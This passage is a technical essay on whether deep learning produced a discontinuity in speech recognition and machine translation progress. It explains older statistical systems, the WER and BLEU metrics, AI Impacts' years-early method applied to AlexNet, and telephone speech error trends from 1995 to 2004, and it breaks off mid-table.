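# Did deep learning break the trend in speech recognition and machine translation?

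## The methods that neural networks replaced, and the scores used to judge them

Speech recognition converts recorded speech into text, and machine translation converts text from one human language into another. For decades both fields relied on statistical programs, which counted patterns in large collections of transcribed speech or translated sentences and then searched for the most likely transcript of a new recording or translation of a new sentence. Neural networks replaced those programs in speech recognition between 2009 and 2012, and in translation around 2016. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets by working through examples.

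The switch to neural networks has a reputation as a sudden leap in both speech recognition and machine translation. Researchers in both fields reported scores on public tests for years before and after the switch, so we can check whether the scores jumped too. In a 2017 review of progress across AI, Sarah Constantin called deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) a discontinuous advance in speech recognition, but found it unclear whether the same was true of translation.

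Checking whether deep learning broke the trend requires knowing what the engineers changed. A jump in the score is easy to interpret if they replaced one part of a system and kept everything else the same, but much harder if they also changed the training data or the test.

### How a Gaussian-mixture system recognises speech

Almost every large-vocabulary recogniser of the 2000s had the same basic design, which *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2008) describes part by part. The program first cuts the recording into overlapping windows about 25 milliseconds long, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. It reduces each window to a list of around 40 numbers that describe how much energy the sound has in different frequency bands and how that energy is changing. Engineers call each list a frame, so one second of speech becomes 100 frames.

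The program also breaks words into phones, the basic sounds of a language, using a pronunciation dictionary. English has about 40 phones, and "bat" contains three. Each phone has its own hidden Markov model, a sequence of usually three states that roughly represent the start, middle and end of the sound. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, with a probability for each option, so the same model can fit both a drawled vowel and a clipped one. The states are called "hidden" because they can't be observed directly in the recording.

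Phones also sound different depending on their neighbours. The "oo" in "mood" differs a good deal from the "oo" in "cool", so engineers built a separate model for each phone between each possible pair of neighbours. With 40 phones, that makes 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 models, far too many to train on the available recordings. Engineers usually merged similar states until 1,000 to 10,000 remained.

The program then needs a number for how well a given frame fits a given state. This is the job of the Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. For state *j* and frame *y*,

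$$b_j(y) = \sum_m c_{jm}\, N(y;\, \mu_{jm}, \Sigma_{jm})$$

where each *N* is a bell curve with its own centre μ and spread Σ, and the weights *c* add up to one. A single curve would fit badly, because speakers of different sexes and accents produce the same sound in different ways and the frames bunch up in several places. The numbers of curves got large. One Gaussian-mixture system for Switchboard, a collection of recorded American telephone conversations, had 9,304 states with 40 curves each, or about 372,000 in total.

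Sound alone doesn't settle which words someone said, so the recogniser adds a language model, which estimates how likely each word is after the two or three words before it. The estimate comes from counting. If "on the" occurs 1,000 times in a body of text and "on the table" occurs 20 times, then "table" gets a probability of about 0.02 after "on the", before some smoothing to leave room for sequences that never occurred. A search program called the decoder then looks for the word sequence *w* with the highest total score for the frames *Y*:

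$$\log p(Y|w) + \alpha \log P(w) + \beta |w|$$

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and it comes from the hidden Markov models and their Gaussian mixtures. *P(w)* comes from the language model, and |*w*| is the number of words. Engineers set α and β by trial and error. Gales and Young give typical ranges of 8 to 20 for α and 0 to −20 for β.

This design was still improving when neural networks arrived. Gales and Young wrote that the basic framework had hardly changed in a decade or more, but that refinements within it had brought "steady and significant progress". Any claim that neural networks broke the trend has to be judged against the progress already under way.

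### The part that the hybrid neural system replaced

The neural networks of 2009–2012 replaced the earlier method for one part of this machinery, the scoring of frames against states. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint paper by groups from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describes the change. The network takes in several neighbouring frames at once, 11 in one of the paper's set-ups, which covers about a tenth of a second. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, where each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and squashes the total into a fixed range. The last layer outputs a probability for every state of the hidden Markov models, and these probabilities add up to one.

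The network gives the probability of a state given the sound, but the older system's decoder uses the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, dividing the network's output by the state's frequency in the training data gives this second probability, up to a factor that is the same for every state. Suppose the network gives 0.6 to a state that accounts for 3% of all frames and 0.3 to a state that accounts for 1%. The scores are 0.6/0.03 = 20 and 0.3/0.01 = 30, so the rarer state has the higher score.

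The rest of the system stayed the same, including the pronunciation dictionary, the hidden Markov models, the language model and the decoder, which is why the new system was called a "hybrid". It also depended on the old system for training. Training the network required the correct state for each frame of speech, and nobody labels a hundred frames for every second of speech by hand. The researchers therefore used a Gaussian-mixture system to align the recordings with their transcripts, and trained the network on the resulting labels. In experiments on voice search, using a more accurate system for the alignment produced a more accurate network.

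Hinton and colleagues pointed to two weaknesses of the mixtures to explain why a network should do better. A mixture models each frame as coming from a single one of its bell curves, so it has no efficient way to represent two things happening in the sound at once. Most systems also used a kind of bell curve that takes little computation but works properly only on numbers that are roughly uncorrelated. Neighbouring frames are highly correlated, so feeding in more of them helped the mixtures much less than it helped the networks.

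The idea was about twenty years old. In the early 1990s, researchers had some success with networks that had a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output), but the gain was too small to replace Gaussian mixtures, and such networks ended up supplying extra inputs to Gaussian-mixture systems. Picheny (2018), in *Konuşma Tanıma*, a lecture on the state of the field by a senior manager at IBM Research, gave the same account. By 2009, better hardware and training methods had made networks with many layers practical, and these began to outperform Gaussian mixtures between 2009 and 2012.

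*Spatial Speech Perception Systems* (2026), a survey, still describes the change as networks replacing the mixtures within a framework that otherwise stayed the same. Single networks that map sound directly to text later replaced that framework too. They now dominate the field, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025).

### Phrase-based systems and neural translation

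The standard translation system before 2016 also searched for the output with the highest combined score. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) describes the model and tests it mostly on German-to-English translation, using text from the European Parliament. Training starts with sentences paired with their human translations. A program links individual words across each sentence pair, then collects every pair of phrases (runs of consecutive words) in which no word is linked to a word outside the pair. These phrase pairs and their probabilities make up the phrase table.

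"Phrase" here means any run of consecutive words, even one that isn't a grammatical unit. The German "es gibt" is literally "it gives" but means "there is", and the table pairs the two. If "there is" appears 100 times among the collected pairs and is matched with "es gibt" in 60 of them, the entry gets a probability of 0.6. Koehn and colleagues collected about 3.2 million distinct phrase pairs from 320,000 sentence pairs, using phrases of up to four words. When they kept only the phrases that were grammatical units, they lost over 80% of the table and the translations got worse.

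To translate a new sentence, the program cuts it into runs, replaces each with an English phrase from the table, and may put the phrases in a new order. The score of a candidate is a product of several factors, and since taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, it can be written as

$$\sum_i \log \phi_i + \sum_i \log d_i + \lambda \sum_i \log w_i + \log P_{LM} + n \log \omega$$

Here φ is the phrase-table probability of each phrase. In its simplest form, the reordering term *d* shrinks with every word the program jumps over, so translating in the original order incurs no penalty. The term *w* measures how plausible the individual words inside a phrase pair are as translations of each other, and good values for its weight λ were around 0.25. *P*<sub>LM</sub> is the same kind of count-based language model that speech recognisers used. The last term gives a small bonus for each of the *n*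 English words, because the other terms favour short output. The program builds the English from left to right and keeps only the best partial translations at each stage; 100 was enough.

Neural translation replaced the phrase table, the reordering model and the separate language model all at once. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described the version that became standard. It has two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder (unrelated to the search program in a speech recogniser, which is also called a decoder). The encoder reads the source sentence forwards and backwards and produces a list of numbers for each word, summarising the word and its surroundings. The decoder then writes the translation one word at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the words it has already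 written and a weighted average of the encoder's lists.

The blend is what people call attention. For output word *i* it is a weighted average of the lists *h*,

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

where *e* is a relevance score that a small extra network computes for each source word. If three source words have relevance scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the next output word depends mostly on the first of them. The weights shift as the translation goes on. When the system of Bahdanau and colleagues translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weight fell on "Area" for the word "zone" and then moved back to the two words before it. Earlier encoder–decoder systems had squeezed the whole sentence into one list of fixed length, and their quality fell off sharply on long sentences.

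Training adjusts all the weights of both networks together to make the human translations in the training text as probable as possible. Koehn and Knowles (2017) observed in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that practically all new research on neural translation used this design by 2017. The field has since moved on to large language models. For example, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) explain in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* that the University of Amsterdam's entry to the 2026 translation contest uses such models to write a pool of candidate translations and then vote on them in pairs.

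The effect of switching to neural networks is therefore easier to test in speech recognition than in translation. In speech, researchers could build a matched baseline with little extra work by keeping the training recordings, dictionary, language model and decoder, and changing only the frame scores. Hinton and colleagues report a Switchboard comparison in which both systems used the same language model. In translation, the old and new systems have no comparable set of shared components, so the closest possible match is to train them on the same text.

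Even training both kinds of system on "the same text" can mean different things, because a phrase-based system can also use text in the target language alone to improve its language model, which the early neural systems were not designed to do. The phrase-based system that Bahdanau and colleagues used for comparison had an extra 418 million words of this kind. Koehn and Knowles dealt with the problem by building two phrase-based systems, one with such text and one without. The neural gain looks larger or smaller depending on which of the two is used, and which comparison is fairer is a matter of judgement.

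### Word error rate

Speech researchers mostly report word error rate, often shortened to WER. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript, using as few corrections as possible, and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) or inserted (*I*). With *N* words in the correct transcript,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} \times 100\%$$

Picheny scored a short sentence by hand. The speaker said "the cat in the hat" and the recogniser wrote "cat is on the green hat". The recogniser deleted the first "the", substituted "is" for "in", and inserted "on" and "green". Four errors in five spoken words give a word error rate of 4/5 = 80%, even though the recogniser got three of the five words right.

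A lower word error rate is better, and zero is perfect. The rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. Every error counts the same, so missing a "the" raises the rate as much as missing a name.

### BLEU

Translation is harder to score because a sentence can have many good translations. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and three colleagues proposed in 2002, has been the usual score since then. It measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation of the same text, known as the reference. BLEU scores have repeatedly agreed poorly with human judgments, as *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) acknowledges, but everyone reported them for most of the period in question.

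The calculation goes through sequences of one, two, three and four words. For each length *n*, the precision *p*<sub>n</sub> is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence earns credit at most as many times as the reference contains it, a rule called clipping, without which a program could score well by repeating "the". BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty *BP*:

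$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times BP \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The penalty is needed because a very short output can have high precision if it includes only words that are likely to match the reference. If the translation has *c* words and the reference has *r*, *BP* = 1 when *c* is larger than *r*, and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise.

Suppose the reference is "the committee will vote on the new budget on friday" (10 words) and a program produces "the committee will vote on the budget the friday" (9 words).

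| Sequence length | Sequences in the output | Matches after clipping | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 8 | 0.889 |
| 2 words | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 3 words | 7 | 4 | 0.571 |
| 4 words | 6 | 3 | 0.500 |

In the top row, the output has "the" three times and the reference has it only twice, so clipping means the third doesn't count as a match. The product of the four precisions is 0.159, and its fourth root is 0.631. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 10/9) = 0.895. The score is 100 × 0.895 × 0.631 = 56.5.

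In practice, the program adds up the matches over a whole test set of a few thousand sentences before it computes the precisions, so one sentence with no four-word match doesn't make the score zero. BLEU also has no natural unit, so readers have to know the test to interpret a score of 30, whereas a word error rate of 10% means one error for every ten words spoken.

### Why scores compare only on the same test

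Some tests are harder than others. Picheny put the error rate on CallHome, another collection of telephone calls, at twice the Switchboard rate, and the error rate on accented speech at 3.4 times the Switchboard rate. A team that switched tests could appear to gain or lose ten years of progress without changing its recogniser.

The number of references has a similar effect on BLEU, because more references give a translation more chances to match. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's English-to-Finnish output at 22.04 against one human translation and 25.25 against two. The Arabic and Chinese tests of NIST, the US standards institute, came with four references each, and the systems on them scored in the high 40s. Those higher scores are not evidence that Arabic is easier to translate than Finnish.

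Even on one test, scores depend on how the scoring script treats the text. The budget example left out the full stop at the end of both sentences. If a script counts each full stop as a separate word, the precisions become 9/10, 6/9, 4/8 and 3/7, and the brevity penalty is slightly milder. The same translation then scores 54.2 instead of 56.5.

Post found that one system's German-to-English translations scored 31.2 under one common way of splitting the text into words and 33.0 under the official script of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's main contest. That 1.8-point gap was the largest across the twelve translation directions Post tested, and the average was around 1.0. Ignoring capital letters added another 1.2 points to the 33.0. Post also checked which method seven influential papers had used, and for four of them, including the paper by Bahdanau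 and colleagues, could not tell for certain. WMT's 2014 English-to-German test also exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many papers don't specify which they used. A difference of a point or two between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of their translation systems.

Speech recognition has the same problem, mostly with numbers. When a speaker says "twelve twenty-five", one recogniser may write it in words and another as "12:25". Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, found that a widely used clean-up script turns the words into "1225" but "12:25" into "12 25", so a flawless transcript of "It's twelve twenty-five" gets a word error rate of 66%.

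Such slips can reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on English speeches from the European Parliament, with and without a prompt that leads it to spell out numbers. Against a transcript with spelled-out numbers, the prompted version looked slightly better, with an error rate of 8.38% against 8.46%. When the researchers converted the numbers to digits in both the transcript and Whisper's output, the prompted version was clearly worse, at 8.36% against 7.87%. To avoid this problem, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, scored 86 recognisers with one standard procedure on 12 collections of speech.

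Nobody did that for the systems of 1995 or 2010 when they came out. A historical comparison therefore has to use one test set at a time, and small gaps between papers, especially in BLEU, may not reflect real differences in quality.

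## How a break from trend is measured, with ImageNet as the example

Records improve in steps of different sizes, so calling one step a break in the trend requires a rule for how big it must be. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI progress might unfold, devised one such rule for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Over about five years, the group collected historical data on bridge spans, explosives, ship sizes and other technologies to learn how often a technology jumps ahead of its trend.

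### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it came. The steps appear in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. A researcher picks a metric, such as the length of the longest bridge, and lists the best known value at each date. To judge a new value, the researcher works out the average yearly progress before it, converts the new gain into years at that rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed:

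$$r = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{t_1 - t_0}, \qquad \text{years early} = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{r} - (t_2 - t_1)$$

Here *x*<sub>2</sub> is the new value, *x*<sub>1</sub> is the last value before it, *x*<sub>0</sub> is some earlier value, and each *t* is the matching date. In AI Impacts' example, a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later it reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the new value came 95 years early.

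AI Impacts calculates *r* as the average rate between two data points instead of fitting a line through all the data, so the researcher has to choose where the current trend began. The researcher treats the trend as a straight line or an exponential curve unless it is very clearly something else. One surprisingly fast step doesn't change the expected rate, but after two in a row the researcher starts a new, faster trend. A new value can be compared with a trend only if there are at least two earlier values.

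A value that comes 10 to 100 years early is a "moderate" discontinuity, and one that comes at least 100 years early is a "large" one. When a trend is noisy or has one data point per century, a new value can easily be decades off the expected line without anything remarkable having happened. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher also judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, which is a subjective judgement. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more in 38 trends, and only 20 were robust.

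The method subtracts the years that passed, so progress that only catches up after a stall doesn't count. Suppose an error rate falls from 25% in 2000 to 20% in 2005, then stays there until a new system reaches 14% in 2010. The six-point gain would have taken six years at the old rate, and five years passed, so the system is only one year early. But this depends on dating the 20% from 2005, when a system first reached it. If another team scored 20% in 2009 and the researcher used that as the last data point, the old rate would drop to five points in nine years, and the same system would come out 9.8 years early. The choice matters for telephone speech, where progress stalled in the late 2000s.

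Only two of AI Impacts' 21 published case studies are about AI, one on image recognition and one on chess. None covers speech recognition or translation, so measuring the changes in those fields in years of progress requires applying AI Impacts' method to new data.

### The AlexNet calculation

The image recognition example comes from the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. Programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then had to name an object in each test photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each program got five guesses per photograph, because a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. The error rate is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

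In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet challenge with a neural network now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) gives the winning error rates up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later ones.

| Year | Winning error rate | Relative reduction since the previous row |
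|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 37% (two years) |

In AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet comes out 3, 4 or 6 years early, depending on the scale. The calculation is short enough to redo in full:

| Scale | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Gain in years at the old rate | Years early |
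|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of 1/error | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1/error | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

None of these reaches ten years, so AI Impacts doesn't count AlexNet as a discontinuity.

All three rows use the same error rates and differ only in how they define steady progress. On the raw scale, steady progress means removing the same number of percentage points every year. On the log scale, it means removing the same proportion of the remaining errors, so going from 50% to 25% counts the same as going from 2% to 1%. The reciprocal, 1/error, is the number of photographs per mistake, which was 3.5 in 2010, 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012. On that scale, steady progress means increasing this number by the same amount every year.

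AI Impacts considers the raw scale the least plausible of the three, because reducing an error rate from 50% to 49% should be much easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. A worse problem is that no 2012 result could have passed the ten-year threshold on this scale. Falling 2.4 points a year, the 2011 error rate would reach zero in less than eleven years, so even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years early.

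It's harder to choose between the log and the reciprocal. The log matches relative reduction, which is easy to interpret. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) uses a similar measure, the logarithm of the odds of an error, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale, AlexNet is 3.7 years early.

The choice of scale changes the answer by a factor of two for AlexNet, but it can matter far more in other cases. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But naval ship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

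### Why two earlier years are too few

Only two ImageNet winners came before AlexNet. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a statistical study of school closures, gives two measurements as the minimum for estimating a slope. But a straight line and an exponential curve can both fit any two points perfectly, so a researcher can't tell from them which shape is right, or how much the winning score normally varies from year to year.

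The size of the jump depends heavily on the 2011 result. On the log scale, AlexNet was 4.1 years ahead of trend. If the 2011 winner had scored 24.8% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been 2.2 years ahead. At 26.8% it would have been 8.6 years ahead, and at 27.2% it would have been 13 years ahead, enough to count as a moderate discontinuity.

The 2011 score may not be comparable with the 2010 and 2012 scores to within a point or so, because the organisers changed the object categories in both 2011 and 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable, because the contest kept the same number of categories and about the same number of photographs. That seems reasonable for a fall in error from 28.2% to 6.7%, but the AlexNet calculation depends on a difference of only 2.4 points. Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with an error of 25.8%, but its error was 27.1%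 in 2012. Its 2012 entry may have been worse, or the new categories may have been harder.

So AlexNet was probably a few years early, but "less than ten" is not a firm result.

### A jump, a change of slope, and a gap over a matched baseline

People who say that a new method broke the trend can mean three different things. One is that the record jumped. Another is that progress became faster and stayed faster. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial for medical statisticians, makes the same distinction between a change in level and a change in slope, and notes that both can happen at once. The standard equation has a separate term for each:

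$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X + \beta_3 TX + \epsilon_t$$

*Y*<sub>t</sub> is the score, *T* is the number of years since the new method arrived (negative before that), *X* is 0 before the method arrived and 1 afterwards, and ε is noise. β<sub>1</sub> is the old slope, β<sub>2</sub> is the jump and β<sub>3</sub> is the change of slope. AI Impacts' thresholds apply to jumps.

ImageNet looks much more dramatic as a change of slope. The winning error rate fell by 9% in the year before AlexNet and by an average of 40% a year in the three years after it. AlexNet's own 36% reduction was close to that later average. But the earlier slope is still based on a single year, and the contest also grew, from 21 teams in its first three years combined to 24 in 2013 alone, so some of the faster progress may have come from extra effort.

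Jumps and changes of slope usually go together. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Land speed records show that the slope can change without a jump. No car was more than ten years early relative to the average progress across all earlier records, but the rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived.

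A change of slope takes longer to establish than a jump because it needs several years of later results, and noise can easily look like one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested a method for detecting sudden accelerations on simulated AI scores. False alarms averaged 38%, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

The last meaning of "break" is a large gap between a new system and a matched baseline, which is an older-style system trained on the same data. This compares two systems at one moment, so it involves no trend. ImageNet comes close to this comparison because every team could train on the same photographs. In 2012, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4%, while the runner-up, which used older methods, had 26.2%. That is a relative reduction of 37%, far too large to be due to the choice of test photographs. The runner-up was also close to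 the 2011 record, so AlexNet's jump from that record was about the same size as its gap over the runner-up. In other fields the jump and the gap can be very different, as three invented histories show.

| | History A | History B | History C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record error, year 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Year 2 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Year 3 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Year 4, new method arrives | 16% | 27% | 27% |
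| Year 5 | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Year 6 | 14% | 21% | 25% |
| Older method on the new system's data, year 4 | 17% | 28% | 36% |

In all three histories, the record had been falling by one point a year (on the raw scale, for simplicity). In history A it falls 12 points in one year, which puts it 11 years ahead of the trend and passes AI Impacts' test. But progress then returns to one point a year, and the older method does almost as well with the same data, so the jump came mostly from the data.

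In history B, the new method is exactly on trend when it arrives and barely beats the older one. There is no jump in year 4, but progress is three times as fast from then on.

History C has the least remarkable record, even though its paper is the most impressive. The paper's method cuts the error from 36% to 27% on the same data, a relative reduction of 25%. But an older-style system trained on much more data had already set a record of 28%, so the new result only continues the trend.

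Checking a history for all three kinds of change gives three chances to find a break. The tutorial recommends deciding which kind to expect before looking at the results, because choosing afterwards makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect.

### What a ten-year jump would take

The ten-year threshold is much harder to reach in a fast-moving field. Take a field that halves its error rate every *H* years, and a new result that comes one year after the last record. To be ten years early, that result has to pack in eleven years of progress, which means dividing the error rate by 2<sup>11/*H*</sup>. Starting from an error rate of 20%:

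| Years the field takes to halve its errors | Error rate needed the next year | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6% | 92% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 78% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 53% |
| 20 | 13.7% | 32% |

A field that halves its errors every three years would have to eliminate nine-tenths of them in a single year to produce a ten-year jump, so it could hardly ever produce one, however good the new method was. AlexNet's 36% reduction would have counted as a ten-year jump in a field that took 17 years or more to halve its errors. At ImageNet's earlier pace of about eight years per halving, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of 9.7%. The contest winners got below that two years later.

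The most extreme breaks AI Impacts found tend to come from slow trends with no ceiling nearby. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and then the first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. An error rate can't improve by a similar amount because it can't fall below zero.

A result can therefore miss the threshold and still be unusual, and AI Impacts has treated one that way. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the largest jump it reports, in 2008, was only four years. AI Impacts called it notable anyway, because progress was otherwise so regular. (Part of that jump came from the testers, who moved some programs to a faster computer at about the time a new version of the program Rybka took the lead.)

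A gain can also be compared with other gains instead of with progress over time. Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning tests and modelled how gains shrink as a test gets older. In their model, about one improvement in fifty is ten times the size of recent ones. On their log-odds scale, AlexNet's gain was 4.7 times the previous year's and about four times the fitted average for the second improvement on a typical test. Gains vary so much in their data that roughly one in ten second improvements would be at least that large. By that standard, AlexNet's gain was big, but gains like it happen fairly regularly across machine learning.

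## Telephone speech before neural networks, 1995–2010

NIST tested recognisers on conversational telephone speech almost every year until 2004. Many of the calls came from Switchboard, a collection of conversations between strangers about an assigned topic. These tests provide a much longer record than the ImageNet contest, which had only two winners before AlexNet.

In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) reported word error rates of 43% for an IBM recogniser in 1995, 19.3% for a Cambridge University recogniser in 2000, and 15.2% for an IBM recogniser in 2004. They put the human error rate at around 4%.

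These figures come from three different tests, and when researchers ran old and new systems on the same calls, they found nearly the opposite of the sharp slowdown the figures suggest. Treated as a single series, the figures show the average relative reduction falling from 15% a year (43% to 19.3% in five years) to 6% a year (19.3% to 15.2% in four years).

### Three error rates from three tests

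Lippmann (1997) explains in *Speech recognition by machines and humans* that the 43% is for phrases taken from Switchboard calls. NIST didn't put together the Switchboard test until five years later.

Error rates on this kind of speech had been even higher in the early 1990s. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) traces the first published figure, about 78%, to a 1993 study mainly about identifying topics and speakers. Lippmann reports an error rate of about 67% for an early attempt with a recogniser that was among the best at transcribing newspaper sentences read aloud. So part of the rapid progress of the mid-1990s came from adapting good recognisers to a new kind of speech. Casual speech is much harder to recognise than speech read from a text. In one experiment Lippmann describes, people had a conversation and later read out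 a transcript of it. The recogniser's error rate was 52.6% on the conversation and 28.8% on the reading.

The 19.3% comes from NIST's March 2000 evaluation, which covered 40 speakers from Switchboard and 40 from CallHome, whose callers were relatives and close friends. NIST (2000) reported 25.4% for Cambridge on both halves together, so the 19.3% must be for the Switchboard half alone. Researchers later used that half to compare neural networks with older systems. The two halves were almost equally long, so Cambridge's error rate on CallHome was about 31%.

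The 15.2% error rate is from NIST's 2004 test, which used different calls. Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues report in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* that the same IBM system had an error rate of 16.1% on the 2003 test and 13.0% on a set of calls used for development.

Results for Cambridge's 2002 recogniser varied even more. It scored 16.4% on the Switchboard test, 19.8% on fresh Switchboard calls in NIST's 2002 evaluation, and 27.0% on calls from mobile phones. Cambridge had used the Switchboard test for development, so it may have tuned the system to those calls. But the recogniser's rough first pass, which dated from 1998, also did worse on the fresh calls, at 35.6% against 31.7%, so the fresh calls were probably just harder. Because results differ this much between sets of calls, the four-point drop from 19.3% to 15.2% is weak evidence of how much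 recognisers improved from 2000 to 2004.

### Progress on the same calls

Comparisons on a fixed set of calls give a more reliable trend.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Relative reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST 1998 test | Cambridge, 1998 | Cambridge, 2000 (11% fewer errors) | 6% |
| Switchboard test | Cambridge, 2000: 19.3% | Cambridge, 2002: 16.4% | 8% |
| EARS progress test | BBN, 2002: 27.8% | Best system, 2003: 17.4% | 37% |
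| EARS progress test | Best system, 2003: 17.4% | BBN/LIMSI, 2004: 13.5% | 22% |
| NIST 2003 test | Best system, 2003: 20.4% | IBM, 2004: 16.1% | 21% |

The 11% is Cambridge's own figure, from Hain, Woodland and colleagues (2000). *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard system* (Woodland, Evermann and colleagues, 2002) also gives an intermediate Cambridge result on the Switchboard test, 18.3% in 2001. The record in these years depended heavily on Cambridge. In March 2000 NIST also tested a two-year-old system from the company Dragon, which had an error rate of 30.0%. The new systems from AT&T, BBN and SRI were no more than a point better than that, and Cambridge was more than four points ahead.

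The pace changed with EARS (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in 2002. EARS aimed to cut the error rate on telephone conversations to a fifth in five years. *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) lists targets of 22.2% in 2003, 15.6% in 2004, 10.0% in 2005 and 5.6% in 2007. That required an average relative reduction of 27% a year. The organisers measured progress on a fixed collection of calls, the progress test, and kept the transcripts and detailed results secret, so teams would have found it hard to tune their systems to it.

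The progress test started from 27.8%, the error rate of a 2002 system from the research company BBN. A year later the error rate was 17.4%, but the field probably improved less than that drop suggests, because BBN's system wasn't the best of 2002. Cambridge won that year's NIST evaluation by a statistically significant margin.

The improvement from 2003 to 2004 is better evidence. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, by Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, reports that a joint system from BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI reached 13.5% on the progress test. Their 2003 joint system had scored 17.5%, so the relative reduction was 23%. IBM's 2004 system achieved almost the same reduction on the 2003 test, scoring 16.1% against 20.4% for the best system of 2003. IBM also had the best 2004 result on the progress test, according to *The IBM 2004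 Conversational Telephony System for Rich Transcription*, by Soltau, Kingsbury and colleagues.

If anything, these comparisons understate the improvement, because the 2004 rules limited computing time. The 2003 BBN/LIMSI system took 480 minutes to transcribe each minute of speech, and the 2004 system took 18.

Errors fell by 6% to 8% a year between 1998 and 2002, then by more than 20% in a single year. At the earlier pace, an error rate takes about 9 to 12 years to halve, and at the later pace about three. A jump expressed as years of progress will therefore look much bigger against the 1998–2002 trend than against the 2003–2004 trend. The speed-up came well before the hybrid neural systems. We can't tell whether it was a lasting change in the trend, because the tests stopped in 2004.

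### Where the gains came from

Most of the progress came from more training data, discriminative training, speaker adaptation and combining several recognisers. The labs measured the effects of many of these separately. The results in the rows below come from different test calls, so only the relative reductions are roughly comparable.

| Change | Lab | Error before | Error after | Relative reduction |
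|---|---|---|---|---|
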